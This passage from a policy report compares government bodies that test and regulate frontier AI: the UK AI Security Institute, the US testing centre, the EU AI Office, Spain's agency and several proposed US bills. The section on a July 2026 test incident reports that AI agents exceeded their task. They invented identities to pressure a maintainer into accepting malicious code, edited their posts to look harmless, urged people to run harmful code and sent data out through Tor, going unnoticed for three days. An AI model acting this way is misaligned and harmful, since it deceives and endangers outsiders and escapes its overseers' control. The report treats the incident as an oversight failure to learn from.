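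Earlier that month, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. De Zoete also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

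Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the exact time between Politico's report and a Telegraph report on 11 October that access would resume. The actual interruption probably differed by company. For Anthropic, it began before Politico's story. The testers already had OpenAI's latest model, and the institute published an evaluation of it on 28 September. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access on a wider scale, according to The Indian Express. In October, Narayan told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

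The institute's good relations with companies therefore did not protect it from the White House. A larger budget would not have helped, because its objection was to foreign testers in general.

### The July 2026 test incident

The institute's most serious failure occurred between 25 and 28 July 2026, when AI agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations on the live internet (AI Security Institute, *Incident Report*, 2026). The exercise compared two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must solve a hacking challenge such as finding a protected file. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. The testers had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure how dangerous the models could be.

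Agents went beyond their task in ten of the 122 runs, and the investigators counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

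In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

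Security staff noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The first actions had gone unnoticed for three days because the institute had only general security monitoring and nothing that watched the tests as they ran.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The institute says they misbehaved because they kept looking for ways to finish a hard task and had not been told to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents misbehaved even when their instructions were correct. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

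The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had added tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task was solvable, and it resumed most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Part of the pause coincided with the dispute over access, so for some weeks that autumn the best-funded government testing body in the world lacked access to some new models and could not run its riskiest cyber tests on the models it had.

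The incident is relevant to the choice of form in two ways. Testing dangerous models is dangerous, so a government that adds testers to a small coordinating office also takes on a laboratory that needs its own security team. The institute also investigated itself. It asked METR, an independent evaluator, for an outside review, but it chose the reviewer and was still negotiating the scope when it published. Its openness counts in its favour. It told GitHub, where the agents had posted their code, published the numbers in August and released an analysis in October of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It also built a test based on the failure, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

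### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the American body, part of the standards agency NIST, as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both countries dropped "safety" from the name within the same few months of 2025, each soon after a change of government. The American centre became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026. A bill to put the centre into law, which a House committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would have given it another name, as Roll Call (2026) reported.

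The US centre gets $10 million a year, the same as in 2024. It has struggled to keep a leader, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has since served as acting director.

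The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed some time before August, when members of Congress began to ask why. In late July, the British institute had still published the two bodies' joint finding that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that asks for this may want better tests, or may prefer one federal body it knows to a range of state regulators.

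In the autumn the administration asked the centre's officials to report informally to an office of the White House. Two former government officials told the Associated Press about the request, speaking anonymously to protect staff still at the centre. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions and referred to the president's Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. Nobody has published the terms of the arrangement, so it isn't clear whether the office can approve, delay or change a finding.

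Critics fear that the president's staff could soften findings on hacking or biological weapons in deference to an industry that the government has largely trusted to police itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such a role. Also, if Congress and the public never see a finding, nobody outside the White House has a reason to act on it.

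The case for the arrangement is that the centre had little influence where it was. An office inside a standards agency, with $10 million and no permanent head, rarely gets a cabinet secretary's attention. Staff close to the president could show him a dangerous result the same day, and he could call the company's chief executive. They might also get a larger budget. The administration has not said how it will check whether companies keep the safety promises they made in September, and the centre's testers would be well suited to that job.

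Both arguments assume that the president's attention will have a strong effect, but they disagree on its direction. The history of the American environmental council suggests that the direction depends on the president. Trump recently described fears about AI's risks as a hoax, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, so he probably would not welcome alarming results. The new arrangement cannot explain the summer's halt in publishing, however, because the halt came first.

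Britain also moved its testers closer to the head of government in 2026. Its institute still posted nine items from the incident report in August to 26 October, three about that incident. Closeness to the leader alone is therefore unlikely to stop a testing body from publishing. The British move was public and formal, and the institute kept its directors, website and habit of publishing. The American centre had lost most of these before the White House became involved.

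### Separating the effects of money, backing, law and host

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Host in late 2026 | Cabinet Office; the science department until July | NIST, with informal reporting to a White House office |
| Yearly budget | £66 million, about $88 million | $10 million |
| Basis in statute | None | None |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Two directors | An acting director who also runs NIST |
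| Published findings, August to October 2026 | Nine posts | None, after a halt |
| Power over companies | None | None |

Money explains much of the difference in capacity between the two bodies, but not why the American one stopped publishing. The British budget is eight or nine times larger and pays for people, computers and the ability to test many models at once, which the American centre could not match under any director. In 2024, on the same $10 million, the American centre published joint evaluations with its British partner, so something other than its budget changed between then and the summer of 2026.

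Political backing fits more of the facts. Three prime ministers from two parties have supported the British institute: Rishi Sunak founded it, Keir Starmer took its technology chief as his adviser, and Burnham promoted it at the United Nations in September. The Trump administration inherited its centre from a president whose policies it rejected. However, backing is hard to measure separately from money, because a budget is one of the main ways leaders show support. Causation may also run the other way, since ministers found it easier to give the institute £120 million after its work on Mythos made it famous.

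Neither body has a statute, which may explain what they have in common but cannot explain how they differ. In both countries a new government changed the body's name without a vote, and the executive moved its reporting line when it wished. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that a statute would shield the American centre from political influence and that the stability could attract better staff. The environmental council's experience suggests that a statute may achieve less. That council's statute kept it in existence while its staff fell to two, and a law that preserves the American centre would not by itself require it to publish.

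The host is the hardest of the four to judge. NIST is a respected scientific agency that writes standards slowly and by consensus, and it has many other duties, so on Biber's theory frontier model testing would struggle for attention there. The British science department had a strong interest in AI and a seat in cabinet. It also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, but the institute still published unwelcome findings. Burnham's reorganisation is closer to a fair test, since it changed the host while the budget and staff stayed much the same. But the institute's test incident happened in the same week and the dispute over access came two months later, so any effect of the new host cannot be isolated.

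The two institutes differ in money, backing and host, and any one of these, or any combination, could explain the contrast between them. Other influences could matter too, and the most important is probably where the AI companies are based. The United States has other agencies that can test models, including the National Security Agency, and the White House can contact the leading developers directly. American officials may neglect their centre because they have these alternatives, whereas Britain needs its institute to get any access to the models. A country without major AI companies should expect its position to be more like Britain's than America's, whichever form of body it chooses.

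Adding a few more cases would not fully solve the problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six governance arrangements, including the British institute, and warns that six cases can show patterns but not causes. The arrangements that oversee the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutions, so the sample cannot show whether the AI's capability or the institutions' weakness produces the strain.

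### Whether the British institute should become a regulator

British ministers have so far kept the institute advisory. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, and the government's reply described its commitment to rigorous research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026, in answer to a question about compulsory safety assessments, Narayan wrote that the institute builds an evidence base for government decisions and that regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under that principle the medicines regulator, for example, would deal with an AI tool that reads scans.

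The principle works less well for frontier models. In the July incident, the agents approached real people from inside a test laboratory, before anyone had used them for a purpose that any sector regulator covers. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face the same month. In June, members of the House of Lords had debated a general AI bill, and one had proposed that a committee of both Houses examine such a law in advance (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The summer's incidents strengthened the argument for a general law.

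Ministers' language shifted slightly in August, when Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if that became the best way to protect the public, but that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. In September Onwurah asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what companies had to report after an incident. By late October Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a magazine article for parliamentary readers, whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

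The Bloomberg column argued in September for giving the institute enforcement powers, citing its track record, its lack of a commercial stake in the results and its distance from Silicon Valley. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the columnist that the institute would be a good candidate for an evaluator, alongside others. A government body that both tests and enforces would move from a finding to a decision more quickly. The column compares such a body with the Federal Aviation Administration and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

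The comparison with the atomic agency is weaker than it looks, because the agency is closer to a technical institute with guaranteed access than to a regulator. Its inspectors check whether states keep to their nuclear commitments, but they cannot close a plant, and serious breaches go to the United Nations Security Council. The column also asks what use it is to monitor a dangerous technology "if you can't stop it from being built". A British law could keep an untested model off the British market, but it could not stop an American company from building one in America.

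Opponents of giving the institute legal powers argue that doing so could weaken its access to developers. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for the institute's tests, which need far more than a copy of the model. The developer switches off its filters, explains how its safeguards work and discusses unfinished fixes. A law can compel a company to hand over a model but can hardly compel this kind of help. If a finding could lead to a fine or a delayed launch, the company's lawyers would review each conversation, and the institute might see more models but learn less about each. Araujo and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2024 when they advised most countries to keep their institutes out of regulation.

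This is a reasonable prediction, but the events of 2026 weaken it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 although the institute had no power to punish it. Trust may also depend partly on the prospect of a law, as Araujo and colleagues suggested. Safety regulators in other industries do get candid information. In American aviation, NASA rather than the regulator collects confidential reports from pilots, so that people can admit mistakes to a body that does not punish them.

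A British statute would only partly solve the September problem. If the law barred the sale of untested frontier models and the White House again asked American companies to withhold them from the institute, a company would have to defy Washington or postpone its British launch. Most would probably postpone. British users would go without the model for a time, and the institute still would not be able to test it.

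Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute look for influence elsewhere. It could help build a British industry of private AI testers, and the national accreditation service would certify them against requirements the institute had helped write. Other governments already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and a certificate based on its methods could become a condition of selling AI to power companies or hospitals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that this would take the institute beyond its remit and need a deliberate political decision. It would also give the institute an industry to promote, estimated to be worth up to £20 billion a year by 2030, and the history of nuclear regulation shows how such a duty can crowd out safety.

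Parliament could instead leave the institute as it is and require companies to report serious incidents and give a government tester access before release. OpenAI has asked to do the former in the United States. A different body would deal with any company that refused. Testers and developers could then talk more freely than under a single regulator, provided that the law limited what the institute could pass to the enforcer. Otherwise, companies would assume that anything they told the institute would reach the enforcer.

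## AI bodies with legal powers, in operation and proposed

The European Union already has a body with the powers that Britain is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that build general-purpose AI models, test the models itself and, in an extreme case, force a model off the European market. Spain has its own agency, which supervises how companies and public bodies use AI. No American AI body has comparable powers, but members of Congress and the heads of two AI companies proposed ways to create such powers during much of 2026.

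### The EU AI Office's duties and powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, months before the AI Act became law. The office is part of the Commission's technology department. The Commission says the office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and supports national authorities. The Act gives the main powers to the Commission, which acts through the office. A later Commission could therefore reorganise the office without a vote in the European Parliament, but it could not drop its duties under the Act.

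A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build products on. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. These providers send the office their safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

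The office can increase the pressure on a provider in steps:

1. It requests documents and other information. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it evaluates the model itself or appoints outside experts, and it can demand access to the model for this purpose.
3. It can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
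4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Above a turnover of €500 million, the percentage limit is higher than the fixed one, so it applies to every large developer. A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

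The office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff before its full powers took effect, including just over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it has no rules to enforce. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, but it will compete for them with the institutes and the companies.

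The office has opened three channels for reporting problems. People with inside knowledge, such as engineers and contractors, can report anonymously. Companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its provider. Members of the public can use a complaints tool, but they must identify themselves, and the tool doesn't cover the obligations on general-purpose models. A member of the public who suspects that a frontier model is dangerous therefore has no formal channel, but can still write to the office.

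### The first months of enforcement

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

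Some requests concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training material or joined informal talks with the office.

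The requests followed the July incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

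These steps show that a legal duty can produce formal questions within weeks, but not that any model became safer. A request for information is an early step, and until its own test environments are ready, the office depends on what companies and outside experts tell it. Its powers apply only to the European market, so it has little to inspect when a company keeps a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The Commission would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

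### Whether a unit of the Commission can be independent

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, a political institution. The office answers to Commissioner Virkkunen, who is also responsible for helping Europe catch up in technology, and the commissioners decide the most important cases together. The office might therefore hesitate to recall an American model during a trade dispute, or to burden a European developer that the Commission is supporting.

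The Commission also proposes EU laws, so it can both enforce the Act and push to loosen it. In 2025 it proposed the amendments known as the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027.

The Commission's record under its other digital laws is the best evidence that it will use its powers. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat their competitors. The fine is good evidence that the Commission will act against a powerful American company, but weaker evidence that it will act on AI safety. Google's competitors gain from such a fine and push for it, whereas few businesses gain when the Commission delays a dangerous model.

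A separate agency might also have weaker powers. Since 1958 the EU's courts have limited how much discretion the institutions can hand over to agencies. Recalling a useful model because it might help a terrorist requires a great deal of discretion, so companies would probably challenge an agency's right to do it. The AI Act offers a partial remedy in a panel of independent scientists, who can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. If the panel also published its alerts after a short delay, the Commission would find them harder to ignore, but it would still make the decision.

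### Spain's supervision agency

Spain's Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) is closer to a full agency in legal form. It is a state agency with its own legal personality, which the French network lacks. Parliament authorised it in the budget law for 2022, with an initial €5 million, and the government approved its founding statute in August 2023. It began work in A Coruña in 2024, and the government planned for about 80 staff.

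Spain's AI agency has limited independence because it belongs to the digital ministry and, by statute, its president is the ministry's secretary of state for AI, who also promotes AI use in the country.

By the end of 2025 the agency's main visible output was guidance. It had supported a government scheme that let companies try out 12 high-risk systems under supervision, and had published 16 guides on complying with the AI Act. In March 2025 the cabinet approved a draft law that would set fines and divide supervision between AESIA and other bodies, including the data protection agency. Spain had founded the agency before the AI Act was law, which gave it time to prepare, but the AI Omnibus later postponed the rules that would have given it most of its work, leaving it little to enforce.

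AESIA's main mandate is to protect people in Spain from harmful uses of AI, while the AI Office's enforcement work concerns the models behind those uses. If a recruitment firm in Seville bought software that rejected older applicants and ran on an American company's model, AESIA would deal with the software and the firm. The AI Office would have to deal with the model's provider if the fault came from the model, and it would take the whole case if the American company had also made the software. AESIA has a clearer duty to supervise, because the AI Office must also support innovation, but AESIA has no authority over the release of a frontier model.

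### The order behind the American proposals

The American proposals are only designs, so they are good evidence of what politicians and companies want and fear, but not of whether a design works. Several of them respond to the same event.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used its export control powers, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to switch off both models for everyone, as senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Schiff's office, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

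The American government can therefore already halt a frontier model without an AI statute, published tests or a hearing. The main bills would partly set proper rules for that power and partly take it away from the officials who now have it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Jay Obernolte, a Republican, as the member who introduced it, though some press reports also credit its co-author, the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives the date of introduction as 23 July. The law firm Crowell & Moring puts it in June, perhaps because Obernolte and Trahan released a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June.

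The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places more duties on larger developers, as the table shows. Each level includes the duties listed above it.

| Developer | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, such a model | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
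| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and license the verifiers. Developers would hire these private organisations, so a verifier may want to please its client. To counter this, the bill requires a verifier to prove its independence from the industry to get a licence, which it can lose if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately safe. The Under Secretary can also order extra assessments. But verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe.

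Their test is also unusual in that a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Engineers can estimate how often a model helps someone make a weapon, but weighing that against the benefits to medicine or the economy is a political judgement. The bill would leave much of that judgement to a private firm.

The strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or even internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving weapons help that is not publicly available, committing attacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight,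 or escaping control.

If a verifier judges that the model in the earlier example, which can break into bank software and is two weeks from release, could cause losses above $1 billion, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger is too close, and the order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to rule. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. A final order, which needs a written finding, lasts another 90 days. The Secretary could therefore act before the model's release, and the two orders together could hold it back for 135 days before a new finding is needed, which is enough time for many repairs.

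A company that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The federal district court in Washington could review a final order, but before the Secretary issued one, a company could go to court only on constitutional grounds.

The weak point is that the emergency power depends on one politician, the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that official, but does not need their agreement. The Commerce Department exists mainly to help American business, so on Biber's theory halting a profitable model would be a secondary duty. The bill also makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so no other agency could step in on that ground if the Secretary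 refused to act.

This clause would only partly limit orders like the one in June, because it applies when the government acts on an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could cite espionage or trade instead and keep its reasons secret.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this provision targets laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. According to Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules*, the June draft would have blocked state laws on frontier safety for three years. The July bill sets no end date. The EPA's losses in 2025 show the danger of relying on a single federal enforcer. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue over some violations,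 which would help, but they could not order a halt.

### The bill for the testing centre

The U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the American testing centre a legal basis. Obernolte introduced this bill too, with one Democrat and three other Republicans, on 18 June, and the House science committee approved it a week later.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's present budget but less than a quarter of the British institute's. Congress would still have to provide the money each year. PRIA, a service that analyses bills, notes that the section creating the centre would expire five years after the bill became law. Congress would then have to vote again to keep the centre.

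Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, as Roll Call reported, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire, so the committee postponed decisions on both funding and staffing. The June discussion draft had included $100 million a year and salaries above the usual government limits.

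The AI Security and Innovation Act would strengthen the centre's testing and protect it from a president who wanted to close it, but would not give it power over companies or a role in decisions. It fits only loosely with the FRONTIER Act, which creates a decision-maker that relies on private testers. Congress could connect the two by requiring the Secretary to obtain the centre's published view before refusing an emergency order.

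### A pause until an agency exists

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. They unveiled it on 23 September, although MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates its introduction to 3 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

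Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor models throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, a penalty described as a "corporate death penalty".

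Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to a full agency with safety as its primary mandate. Companies can normally keep releasing models while a government argues about their regulator, but under this bill they would have to wait for the department to open. The industry would therefore have a strong reason to want it open quickly. Opponents of AI would have a reason to delay it, and could prolong the pause by blocking its budget or the appointment of its leaders. In the EU, two years passed between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers. A similar interval in the United States would mean a two-year pause.

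The definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. The sponsors' summary refers to systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring's summary also includes other criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. The July incidents suggest that some existing models may already meet part of that description, so the department might first have to decide whether products on sale were illegal.

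A few employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, but it had poor prospects in a Republican Congress. The president would also choose the head of a cabinet department and could remove them. President Trump dismissed calls to slow down AI, so a department under him might well have approved most models.

### An industry-funded body on the model of FINRA

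In the summer of 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies offered competing designs. In June Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for binding regulation. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power, from the day it opened, to block releases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

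In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, so that the body could afford leading scientists and enough computing power. The body would set benchmarks and update them regularly, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from. National laboratories and federal agencies would help with national security tests.

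Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies. Hassabis told Axios he hoped it would be working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

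The main attraction of the body Hassabis proposed is its budget. Leading companies could easily pay for a laboratory larger than Britain's, and the body could offer higher salaries than a civil service can. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

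Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, accept that this form could work but think the hard decisions come later. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They raise several problems:

- Companies that pay their own evaluators could repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.
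- The body would hold early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies. FINRA's examinations have never produced secrets of that kind.
- European and Asian allies may not trust an American body that American companies pay for.
- Companies now grant access one release at a time and could withdraw it.
- Nobody has a settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the model changes.

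Nguyen and colleagues would keep FINRA's basic idea but divide the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe", and companies would pay for testing tools shared by all evaluators. Institutions with a public purpose, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil liberties group, would carry out the evaluations. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement to provide both funding and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Certification would also cover a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a single test result soon goes out of date.

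Nguyen and colleagues give a convincing answer on money and access but a less complete one on power. They specify who should write the standards and run the tests, but not who should stop a release when the test results are bad. Firms obey FINRA largely because a broker who leaves or loses membership generally cannot deal with the public. An AI body would need a similar legal penalty, and only Congress could create a lasting one.

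### Anthropic's draft and the role of the judge

In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

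The department could not halt a model itself but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match the FRONTIER Act's, but its list of dangers is shorter. It includes biological weapons, cyber-attacks and escape from the developer's control, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes this as an early private draft, so the details may change.

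Requiring a judge's order protects a company from a hostile government, which Anthropic had reason to want after the June order and a separate ban by the Pentagon. It could also protect the public, since a finding that has held up under a judge's questioning is harder to dismiss as political. But the requirement takes time and raises the burden of proof. American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two, but a judge would have to assess disputed technical evidence, some of it secret, about harm that had not yet happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, court review comes after the order is issued.

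The draft is also milder than Amodei's June proposal for an agency that could block a release by itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company that writes the rules for its own regulator has an obvious interest in a high threshold, but this threshold is the same as in a bill that members of both parties sponsored.

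### The designs compared

| Body or proposal | Who tests | Who decides | Who pays | What it can order | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Developers; the office or experts it appoints | European Commission | EU budget | Information, access, safeguards, recall, fines | EU courts |
| Spain's AESIA | Mostly the makers of AI systems, who document their own tests | The agency, for its share of the rules | Spanish state | Correction or withdrawal of AI systems in Spain | Spanish courts |
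| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary | Developers pay their auditors and presumably their verifiers | Suspension for 45 days, then 90, renewable | Federal courts in Washington |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The federal testing centre | Nobody new | Taxpayers | Nothing | No orders to overrule |
| Sanders and Casar | New department | New department | Taxpayers | Refusal of approval, removal of abilities, destruction | Presumably the courts; the president can dismiss its head |
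| Hassabis | Standards body, with national laboratories | Standards body | Mostly industry | Nothing at first; later, no US release without a pass | Presumably the federal agency that oversees it |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Public-interest institutions | Not specified | Industry for tools, others for standards | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Developers may pay | Suspension of release or use | Higher courts |

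Only the EU, the Sanders and Casar bill and the later stage of Hassabis's plan give one institution the right to examine a model and the power to stop it. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft rely on private testers, largely because Congress could license them faster than the government could hire its own. But there aren't enough independent testers for this to be a sound reason. METR, which Britain's institute asked to review its July incident, is one of the few organisations that do this work, and several very large developers would need a verifier at the same time. The FRONTIER Act at least requires GAO to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

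### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of all three American bills will probably have to reintroduce them.

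The Democrats' large majorities are not enough to pass a law alone. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and the Democrats are 31 and 11 short. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, four more than they have. A new agency therefore needs either President Trump's signature or a good number of Republican votes. A bipartisan agreement is possible, since the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

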